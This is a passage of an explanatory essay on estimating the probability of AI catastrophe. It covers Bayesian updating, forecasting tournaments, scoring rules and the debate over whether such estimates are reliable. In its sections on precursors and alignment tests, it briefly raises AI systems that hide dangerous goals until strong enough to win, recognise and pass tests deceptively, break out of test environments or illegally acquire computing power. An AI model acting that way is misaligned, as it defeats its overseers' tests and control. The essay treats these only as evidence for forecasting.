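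The difference between the two cases comes from the priors, not the data. An eccentric alien could believe that physics works normally except that Moon-sized meteors pass harmlessly through planets. Her theory fits everything the aliens have seen, so the likelihood ratio between it and ordinary physics is also 1. The other aliens reject it because the exception is arbitrary, which is a judgement about priors. Nearly everyone would extend known physics to a large meteor in the same way, but people disagree about how to extend what they know about today's AI systems to superhuman ones.

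The author also claims that the result holds for a perfect reasoner, but the reader's argument against this is stronger. Computers and people are made of atoms, and physicists understand ordinary atoms well. Anna and Ben agree on the laws of physics but disagree about what those laws lead to when people build superintelligence, which they could learn by running a million simulations. Much of the missing information is therefore already available to a perfect reasoner. Real forecasters can't run the simulations, so their disagreement may well last.

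Present evidence can also change a real forecaster's P(doom) without any catastrophe. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 0.7 chance that training gives superhuman systems safe goals. If it doesn't, he thinks there is a 0.6 chance that companies will notice and fix the problem in time. His probability of safety is

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88

If experiments then convince Ben that training does not produce safe goals, his P(doom) rises from 0.12 to 0.4. The author would say that Ben can still be an optimist by relying on the companies. He can, but he has lost one of his two reasons for optimism and should be less confident.

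### Evidence that pushes people apart

Anna and Ben agreed on what each observation meant. When two people disagree about that, the same evidence can move their beliefs further apart, even if both are rational by Bayesian standards. Nielsen and Stewart give the example of two polling experts and an election with four candidates, two from each party.

| Candidate | Party | First expert | Second expert |
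|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 2 | A | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 3 | B | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 4 | B | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The first expert gives party A a 5/12 chance of winning, and the second gives it 7/12. Then they learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their parties' primaries. The first expert's probability for party A falls to 1/3, because she thinks the party has chosen its weaker candidate. The second expert's rises to 2/3, because he thinks it has chosen its stronger one. Two people's credences diverge in this way whenever the likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person with the lower credence and above 1 for the other.

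*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* applies the idea to an AI model that finds many unknown security flaws in software. Anna might take this as a sign that AI systems will soon be able to break into anything, while Ben might take it as a sign that defenders will fix the flaws first. If the discovery doubles Anna's odds on the high-risk theory and halves Ben's, her P(doom) rises from 0.725 to 0.76 and his falls from 0.125 to 0.09.

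The author concludes that the gap between rival frameworks moves up and down at random and may take far too long to close. This is partly mistaken, because two people can agree about P(doom) long before they agree about the odds on each theory. The author measures the gap by comparing their odds on a logarithmic scale, which counts them as agreeing only when the odds are equal. After the five strong observations, Anna's odds on the high-risk theory are 2,187 to 1 and Ben's are 27 to 1. Hers are still 81 times as high as his, as they were at the start, but their P(doom)s are now less than three percentage points apart.

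The essay also overstates how long the random walk takes. Suppose the gap is ten steps wide, and each observation widens or narrows it by one step. If 40 per cent of observations widen it, the gap closes after 50 observations on average. If 49 per cent do, the average is 500. The wait is inversely proportional to the margin by which narrowing observations outnumber widening ones, whereas the essay's appendix says it grows "superexponentially". If more than half of the observations widen the gap, it will probably never close, and the author would be right. But Bayes' theorem doesn't determine that share, so someone would have to go through the evidence about AI and count.

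### Agreeing on a warning beforehand

Forecasters with opposing views of AI risk have often failed to persuade one another. To remedy this, the author proposes that they look for precursors, observable events that would have to come before a catastrophe, and agree in advance on what each one would mean. One example is an AI system that illegally acquires $100 million worth of computing power on its own. The author admits that the idea is not new.

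Suppose Anna and Ben agree that a precursor has a 60 per cent chance of happening by 2030 if the high-risk theory is true and a 10 per cent chance if the low-risk theory is. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 6, and their P(doom)s become 0.79 and 0.35. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 0.44, and their P(doom)s become 0.65 and 0.09. The gap between them narrows from 60 percentage points to 44 in the first case and 56 in the second. A single precursor is therefore not enough to close the gap, but several independent ones could narrow it a lot.

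Even if Anna and Ben agree that doom can't happen without the precursor, seeing the precursor may not help them tell which theory is true. If both theories give the theft of computing power a 60 per cent chance, the theft isn't evidence for one theory over the other. The agreement does limit their forecasts, because doom by 2030 can't be more likely than something that must happen first. If they give the theft a 10 per cent chance by that date, their P(doom) for 2030 is at most 10 per cent.

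Precursors are a poor test of the theory that AI systems will behave perfectly until they are strong enough to win. If that theory is true, there will be no thefts or warnings beforehand, so a decade without them is no evidence against it. Its supporters can still name other things they would expect to find, such as systems that behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. If they can't name any, no evidence from before the catastrophe will change anyone's mind about the theory, and the essay's argument applies to it in full.

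METR's finding in October 2026 that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed looks like a precursor of an intelligence explosion. It would have been more useful if believers and sceptics had each recorded beforehand how likely they thought a doubling was. Without those forecasts, Cotra could extrapolate it to superintelligence within a year, while someone who shares Thorstad's view that ideas get harder to find can treat it as a temporary gain. The finding could also raise P(S), the probability that a Singularity arrives, a good deal without affecting P(D | S), since both a safe system and a dangerous one could speed up research.

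Alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend, bear more directly on P(D | S). Dangerous systems may still pass by recognising the test. If they pass 90 per cent of the time and safe systems pass 99 per cent of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.91 for danger and a failure has a ratio of 10. A pass is then weak evidence of safety and a failure is strong evidence of danger, provided everyone accepted those percentages before the test. Otherwise, an optimist can blame a failure on a badly designed test, and a pessimist can dismiss a pass as deception. Real incidents, such as an AI agent breaking out of its test environment, are open to the same dispute, because one person may see dangerous goals where another sees a security flaw that engineers can now fix.

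### Updates a forecaster can see coming

A forecaster who plans to wait for evidence should ask what she expects it to do to her credence. Suppose she thinks the system in the last example is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. It will probably pass the test, and her credence that it is dangerous will then fall slightly, from 0.5 to 0.476. It has a small chance of failing, and her credence will then jump to 0.909. The average of the two, weighted by how likely they are, is

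0.945 × 0.476 + 0.055 × 0.909 = 0.5

which is where she started. This holds for any evidence and any coherent forecaster. She may know which way her credence will probably move, since here it has a 94.5 per cent chance of falling. But she can't expect it to rise or fall on average, because if she did, she should already have changed it.

The rule exposes a common inconsistency. Someone might put P(doom) at 5 per cent today but say that she would put it at 40 per cent if a company announced a superhuman system. If she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of such an announcement in the next ten years, and trusts the judgement she would make then, she can already work out that her P(doom) today should be at least 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. If she thinks she would only be panicking, she should keep the 5 per cent and plan to distrust her later fear.

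It also limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. The chance that a credence will ever grow to x times its present size is at most 1/x. A person with a P(doom) of 1 per cent must therefore be at least 90 per cent sure that it will never reach 10 per cent, which is a strong commitment for someone who says that nobody can foresee what AI will be like in a decade. Likewise, a person at 99 per cent must be at least 90 per cent sure that it will never fall to 90 per cent.

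Repeated swings are suspicious for the same reason. A coherent forecaster at 20 per cent has at most a 2/3 chance of later reaching 30 per cent, and from there has at most a 7/8 chance of returning to 20. The chance of ten such round trips is less than 0.5 per cent. Someone whose P(doom) rises and falls with each month's headlines is probably reacting to how vivid the news is rather than how strong the evidence is.

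Obeying these rules doesn't make a prior correct, and neither does avoiding a Dutch book. But the rules let a forecaster use evidence she expects to see, which helps when the real evidence may arrive too late.

### Whether anyone could verify doom

The second half of *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that any computer program that sorts simulated futures into "doom" and "not doom" must get some wrong, because it has to answer after a finite time. Doom means that humanity permanently loses its potential, so there is some date after which it never recovers. Observers can't confirm this however long they wait, because a recovery might still come later.

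That inference is correct, but it matters less than the author suggests, because an event can have an exact probability even if nobody could ever verify it. For the coin with a 0.3 chance of having two heads, the probability that it will land heads every time from some toss onward is exactly 0.3, although no finite number of tosses could prove that it will. A person can work this out from what she believes about the coin, without a program that classifies infinite sequences.

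The essay's theorem about such programs is also weaker than it sounds. It shows that a program L bits long must have an error of at least about 2^(−L), up to a constant factor. For a 1,000-bit program, as long as about 125 characters of text, that minimum is around 10^(−301), so the theorem doesn't rule out a short program that is right almost all the time. The essay also has a result that some futures are so hard to classify that no general method could do it. This result assumes that permanent loss is as hard to recognise as the hardest problems of the same logical form, and there is no proof that such futures make up a noticeable part of P(doom).

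The question of whether humans will be extinct by 2100 avoids the problem because it has a deadline. Forecasters could also set a deadline for loss of control by asking whether humans will be governing themselves on 1 January 2200, instead of whether they have lost control forever. But that is a different question, because it leaves out the possibility that humans regain control later, such as in 2250.

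Greaves considers a different solution in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. A definition of catastrophe can be ex post, based on how history turns out, or ex ante, based on humanity's prospects at a particular time. On an ex ante definition, a catastrophe happens when those prospects collapse, even if humanity later recovers by luck, so nobody has to wait forever to find out whether one has happened. But the prospects are themselves a matter of probability, and Greaves asks what kind of probabilities the definition should use. If they are personal credences, Anna and Ben could look at the same world in 2100 and disagree about whether doom had already happened.

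Vague words cause trouble even when there is a deadline. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that a credence is a degree of belief that a statement is true, so it requires the statement to be either true or false. Many statements are true in one sense and false in another. For example, a refrigerator that contains only an eggplant has water in it, but not in the sense a thirsty person means. Ngo would like to give such statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1, though he concedes that nobody knows how to define those degrees properly.

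A reader of his essay replied that the statement about water has several meanings, each simply true or false, and that a number for "how true" it is would hide which one the speaker intended. This reply works well for extinction. A Singularity might leave behind people who have changed their genes so much that they are a new species, or copies of human minds running on computers. A forecaster can give extinction a probability of 0.1 if these count as human and 0.25 if they don't. She then has two clear credences, so she doesn't need degrees of truth. The reply works poorly for humanity's potential, because she can't yet list all the meanings of that term.

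Ngo's other objection is about where hypotheses come from. He thinks most scientific work is building models, and that Bayesianism has almost nothing to offer there. If every physicist with a doctorate had contributed one bit of usable evidence about how to unite quantum mechanics with general relativity, enough to halve the remaining possibilities, the problem would have been solved long ago. Physicists lack a good theory to test. Much like Binmore, he would keep Bayesian methods for cases in which the list of hypotheses is already complete. Anna and Ben's two theories are such a case only because the example assumes there are no others.

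Ngo concludes that nobody should be very confident about subjects for which nobody has a sophisticated model, and he names superintelligence as one of them. This counts against a P(doom) of 99 per cent or 0.01 per cent, but allows a credence in between as long as the forecaster makes clear whether it comes from a tested model or from speculation. A percentage alone doesn't show which, so anyone who hears one needs to ask how the forecaster arrived at it and how accurate her other forecasts have been.

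## What published P(doom) estimates show about forecasting skill

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is the largest attempt to answer both questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate the chance of human extinction, explain their reasons, and make other forecasts that it could check within a few years. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so some participants have probably changed their minds since.

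### The tournament

The organisers recruited 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts about the next year or two. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, they hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to shared answers. Participants made forecasts, explained them and revised them over four stages of discussion in teams. They could win money for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

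The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, and no one could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. For questions about events after 2030, they therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. If careful people tend towards the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to look for the truth oneself. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this method fails when extra effort brings nobody closer to the truth. It also fails if there is an easier way to predict the answers, and in any future tournament people could start from the published results of this one.

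The table shows estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about how fragile civilisation is rather than AI in particular.

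Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that few participants changed their minds. They find this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result can prove them wrong for decades. They also report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only about the distant future, and that those participants overestimated how worried everyone else was.

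The extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of bias, since someone who expects danger only after a Singularity would expect much the same from the next few years as a sceptic. Misjudging other people's opinions is better evidence, since it suggests that the most worried participants overestimated how common their own view was.

The tournament's format may also have kept participants from agreeing. They argued through written comments, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Forty-two per cent of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The median of 3 per cent therefore comes from people who volunteered for months of debate about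 human extinction, and other AI researchers might have answered differently.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This might mean that the lower estimates are more reliable. But superforecasters scored higher mainly because they were better at predicting one another, and they belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts.

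### What the two sides disagree about

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. They defined AGI as AI that can cheaply replace human labour altogether, or that changes the economy as much as that would. The first row below differs from the tournament's medians because not every participant answered this follow-up.

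| Median estimate of extinction by AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

When both groups assumed that AGI was coming, the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times without that assumption. This suggests that people disagree more about P(D | S), the chance of doom after a Singularity, than about P(S), the chance of a Singularity, although AGI in this sense need not bring a Singularity. With a deadline of 2200, the experts' median was only a little over twice the superforecasters', so part of the disagreement is about how quickly extinction would follow.

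In a later study, the institute brought together 22 people with sharply opposed views of AI. The concerned group, all of them experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The groups worked together to find cruxes, or questions whose answers would change people's minds, that would be resolved by 2030. They expected the answer to one of the best cruxes to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one point. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics giving a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would lead to extinction, a great fall in population or widespread misery.

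Experts and superforecasters with opposite views of AI risk searched for a test that would soon distinguish between their theories, but the tests they found were weak. The study is small, but it supports the claim that rival theories of AI can predict nearly the same near future. The sceptics' low P(doom) estimate for this century partly reflects their view that large changes take a long time.

The wording of a question can matter more than any of these arguments. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* quotes a survey in which the institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5 per cent. The institute then showed members of the same sample the odds of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000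 times lower. The median for extinction by AI fell from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million.

The second version changed both the format and the examples, so the survey doesn't show which change mattered. Either way, respondents can't have been reporting a settled credence. The effect would probably be smaller for experts and superforecasters, since many experts already had a view and superforecasters have practice with small probabilities. But the institute had not tested this on either group, and even a hundredth of the effect would lower the experts' median from 3 per cent to well below one in a thousand.

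### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities the groups had given to the outcomes of four tests.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
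|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had given these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent. If we treat each group as a single forecaster, the Olympiad result alone gives a likelihood ratio of 3.7 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, but this overstates the evidence because general progress in AI raised all four scores together.

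The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually did. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on these questions. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also concludes.

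Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though the medians still didn't beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

The organisers hoped to use the short-range results to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. They sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so participants who had forecast the past three years well were about as likely to be worried about extinction as those who had forecast them badly.

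This result is disappointing for anyone who wants to choose a P(doom) by track record, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of forecast are unrelated. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and participants differed little in accuracy, so the study could easily have missed a weak connection. More of the questions resolve in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance, and experts 9 per cent, that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The institute has also announced a panel that will record the same experts' forecasts of AI progress over time. That record can show which experts predicted an acceleration before it happened.

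### Long-range forecasts and changes of regime

Superforecasters earned their name on short-range questions. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, note that they were significantly less successful on questions more than 12 months ahead. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about events up to 78 years ahead. Its organisers knew this was difficult, and a few months before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and early signs of long-run outcomes are hard to find.

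The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where expertise gave no advantage even in the short run. How far ahead people can forecast therefore depends on the subject, and a 25-year forecast is not hopeless in every field.

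The forecasts from 1988 spanned the collapse of the Soviet Union, which was a kind of regime change. But governments still decided who built nuclear weapons, and they still had many of the same motives, so a forecaster could keep using much of what she knew. After a Singularity, she would not have this continuity in the agents who matter most.

The two simple algorithms show why a good record may not help in forecasting what follows a Singularity. An algorithm that predicts no change does well until something changes, and its record doesn't show when it will fail. Extending a trend has the same weakness. A human forecaster may understand more than an algorithm, but if all her successes come from one regime, her record can't show whether she relied on knowledge that also applies to the next. Evidence from tournaments bears mainly on P(S), because forecasters have practised on the kind of events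 that come before a Singularity but have no checked forecasts of what follows one.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in 2024, after the tournament's long-range estimates came out but before the institute reported how accurate the near-term forecasts had been. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by counting past cases, calculating from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust her judgement. They argue that none of these works for extinction by AI.

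Estimating a probability by counting past cases requires a reference class, and the choice of class matters more as events become less alike. Choosing a different set of past drivers might change an insurer's estimate of accident risk by 20 per cent, which is still accurate enough for insurance. A forecaster asking in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could have looked at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Past transformations do make a new one less surprising, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they say none of these cases tells us anything about whether people will build superintelligent AI, and they themselves say the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. They are right that the cases don't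 tell us whether people will lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. In real life, astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth from the thousands of small impacts they have seen. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out what size of impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. For AI, some researchers assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain. This assumption is far less well supported than those behind the asteroid model, and it doesn't address whether people could control AGI.

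That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons participants gave in the 2022 tournament and found almost no quantitative models. One argument was that an AI might cool the Earth to make its computers run faster and wipe out humanity by accident. Another was that an AI would look for resources in space and leave people alone. Even a forecaster with a model would have to allow for the chance that it is wrong, and she couldn't calculate that chance from the model itself.

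Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. In some circles, a high P(doom) shows commitment to the cause. These are plausible sources of bias, but Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict AI must justify their own numbers first. The tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress. If they also expect AGI too late, that mistake may have lowered their estimates of extinction by 2100, even if other biases raised them.

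### Measuring skill at rare events

People could still trust a forecaster who couldn't explain herself if her record were good enough. Forecasters measure records with scoring rules. Let p be the probability someone gives an event, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two most common scores are

Brier score = (p − o)²

logarithmic score = ln(p) if the event happens, and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

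A perfect forecast scores 0 under both the Brier and logarithmic rules. Someone who gives rain a 0.7 chance gets a Brier score of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, where lower is better. The same forecast gets a logarithmic score of −0.36 if it rains and −1.20 if it stays dry, where higher is better. Under either rule, people get their best expected score by stating their real credence.

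Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that these scores can't show whether someone exaggerates small risks. Two forecasters, F and G, predict different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1 per cent. F is the better forecaster, but each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95 per cent chance of a better average score.

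The numbers are so large because only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1 per cent, and G loses very little even on those. If ε is her minimum of 0.01, F's average advantage over all events is about

ε² ÷ 4 = 0.000025 on the logarithmic score

ε³ ÷ 3 = 0.0000003 on the Brier score

Luck affects the score on a single event thousands of times more than this does, and its effect on the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are rough, and a fuller calculation gives about two billion and two trillion.

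Most of the difficulty, however, comes from giving F and G different events, so that luck affects their scores separately. If they predicted the same events, their scores would differ only on the rare ones, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. If they predicted only events with a true probability below 1 per cent, about 1,000 would be enough. The test is easier still if the true chances are around one in a million. A person who gave 1 per cent to 300 independent events of that kind would expect three to happen, and if her forecasts were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5 per cent.

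Contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor claim, a habit of overestimating small risks is detectable, but only by testing a forecaster on hundreds of rare events that people can check, such as particular floods or power failures. Passing that test would show that she handles small probabilities well, but it wouldn't show that she knows what a superhuman agent would do. The lack of a reference class is a greater obstacle to judging P(doom) estimates than the scoring rules are.

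They also point out that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. They infer that a forecaster who is unsure should report the higher end of her range, but this doesn't follow. Suppose she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01 per cent or 1 per cent. Her best report under either rule is the average, 0.505 per cent, which is also her credence. In a footnote, they grant that scoring rules reward the average, but suggest that the median may be closer to what people mean by a true belief.

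### Estimates for other catastrophes

People have also produced doubtful numbers for dangers other than AI. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard, and rated the methods behind them. They found that 45 per cent of their sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument. The table shows some of the ratings.

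| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | Asteroids, volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Asteroids, climate, pandemics |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | Asteroids, climate, nuclear war, overall risk |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | AI, nuclear war, overall risk |
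| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Pandemics, nuclear war, overall risk |

Having data and a model doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate. Researchers who disagreed about experiments on dangerous flu viruses used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of an infection in the laboratory by the chance that it spreads outside. Their estimates of pandemic risk differed by a factor of more than ten million. Another researcher compared two estimates of the chance of an extreme solar storm and concluded that it lay "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

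titotal shows how this happens with a record of over 13,000 terrorist attacks in 50 years. The number of deaths per attack follows a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human race gives a chance of extinction by terrorism of three in a billion over the next 50 years. But the data cover attacks that differ in size by a factor of about a thousand, and extinction lies a further ten million times beyond the largest. A slight bend in the curve could make the answer a thousand times smaller. The forecast fails without any Singularity, simply because nothing in the record is close to the event.

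Multiplying published survey medians can produce a P(doom) that few respondents believe. Suppose three people put the chance of superintelligence at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the chance of extinction if it arrives at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, respectively. Both medians are 0.5, so multiplying them gives a P(doom) of 0.25. But the three people's own P(doom)s are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, with a median of 0.09.

Beard and colleagues recommended more structured discussion, especially for AI. In the Delphi technique, for instance, experts answer in rounds and see an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons before they revise. Such methods can work well. When David Manheim asked experts on infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they tended to reject the idea. He then asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and after that what such a disease would have to be like,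 and most of them reached reasonable agreement. Participants in the 2022 tournament also exchanged reasons, over several months, but didn't reach agreement about AI. One likely explanation is that Manheim's experts shared a theory of how diseases spread, while the tournament's participants had no such theory of what advanced AI would do.

### Replies to the objection

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could know this if estimates of the risk are so unreliable. They can answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That may be right as a principle of government, but it doesn't help estimate the risk.

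Numbers can also reveal disagreements that words hide. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her P(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that the numbers mean little to policymakers, since they would expect an optimist's figure to be about a thousand times lower. But if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed that she and they meant different things by the word.

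Another reply is that a group's forecast can sum up confusing news. In December 2021 the forecasting website Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Its forecasters gave 34 per cent on 15 December, 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent by 11 February, while some newspapers were still confidently predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This was impressive, but the forecasters could follow troop movements week by week, had some idea of how governments behave before a war, and learned the answer within three months. People forecasting doom after a Singularity have none of these advantages.

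One example that defenders use illustrates both the value of numbers and how easily small ones go wrong. Someone puts her P(doom) at one in a million. She thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that cuts off power across the United States for a day, and says such an attack would raise her P(doom) to one in a thousand. But then her P(doom) today should be at least

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

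which is one in 100,000, or ten times what she said. Nobody could have found the inconsistency if she had only called the risk negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Scott Alexander that people can give probabilities to unique events. They describe their objection to P(doom) estimates as empirical, because the estimates are unreliable now and better evidence could in theory change that, though they don't expect it to. They repeated the objection in a 2025 essay that treats AI as a normal technology. The objection would still apply if AI advanced slowly and people stayed in charge throughout, since forecasters would still have no record of extinctions. The model-failure argument, by contrast, depends on a Singularity. Even perfect forecasting records would not refute it, because they would all predate the Singularity.

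Narayanan and Kapoor welcome forecasts of AI milestones, since forecasters can build up a record on them, provided the questions are precise and worth asking. The combined forecast of more than 1,300 people on Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by results in mathematics, physics and computer science exams. A stricter question, such as when AI will develop its own successor without human help, would be harder to write and to settle, but its answer would directly inform P(S).

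## Making decisions with a range of probabilities or none

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI even if nobody can justify a P(doom). In the March 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody could foresee where AI would lead and that people should go ahead with it anyway.

### From uncertainty to safety

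Cowen compares AI to the printing press and fossil fuels. Hardly anyone alive when either began could foresee much of what it would bring, so he recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario for AI as unlikely. He distrusts long arguments for extinction because he thinks it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a complicated future would work, so people who keep arguing tend to become more pessimistic. He still supports alignment research and has funded some.

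Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what it would do, but that would be a poor reason to ignore it.

Alexander considers three possible better versions of Cowen's argument. One is that no invention has ever killed everyone, so the base rate is close to zero. He answers with a rival reference class, the earlier human species that more intelligent successors replaced. Another is that nobody has proved the danger. Early in 2020, doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, but there was also no evidence that it didn't.

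The third candidate is closest to Cowen's claim that extinction is a distant possibility, like every other future anyone might imagine. Alexander makes the usual objection to the principle of indifference, that the answer depends on how people divide up the scenarios. A simpler problem is that doom is a group of scenarios, so it can be likely even if each of them is unlikely. If there were 100 equally likely futures and everyone died in 30 of them, each future would have a probability of 1 per cent, but P(doom) would be 30 per cent.

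Cowen also has an argument that doesn't commit the fallacy. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so a safe future without AI isn't an option. He argues that AI could bring great benefits and help with other existential risks, and he would rather America led its development than China. This argument compares risky options, so it doesn't require AI to be safe. But it does depend on predicting the benefits, and Cowen's agnosticism applies to them as much as to the dangers. He can't consistently say that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI and also that the good will considerably outweigh the bad.

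A comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* distinguishes a technology's long-run effects from its immediate ones. Engineers can say that a reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society. This is a fair point about engineering, but people agree much less about how AI systems would fail than about how reactors would.

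Like Cowen's agnosticism, the model-failure argument undermines low estimates as well as high ones. If no model links present evidence to what follows a Singularity, a P(doom) of 0.1 per cent is as unjustified as one of 30 per cent, and so is the conclusion that the risk is too remote to matter. The forecaster described earlier, who knew nothing about the aftermath, had a P(doom) between 0.014 and 0.314, and nothing in the argument favours the lower end of that range.

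### When a decision needs a single number

Suppose doom would cost 100 units, and a government can buy a measure that removes a tenth of the risk. The expected saving is

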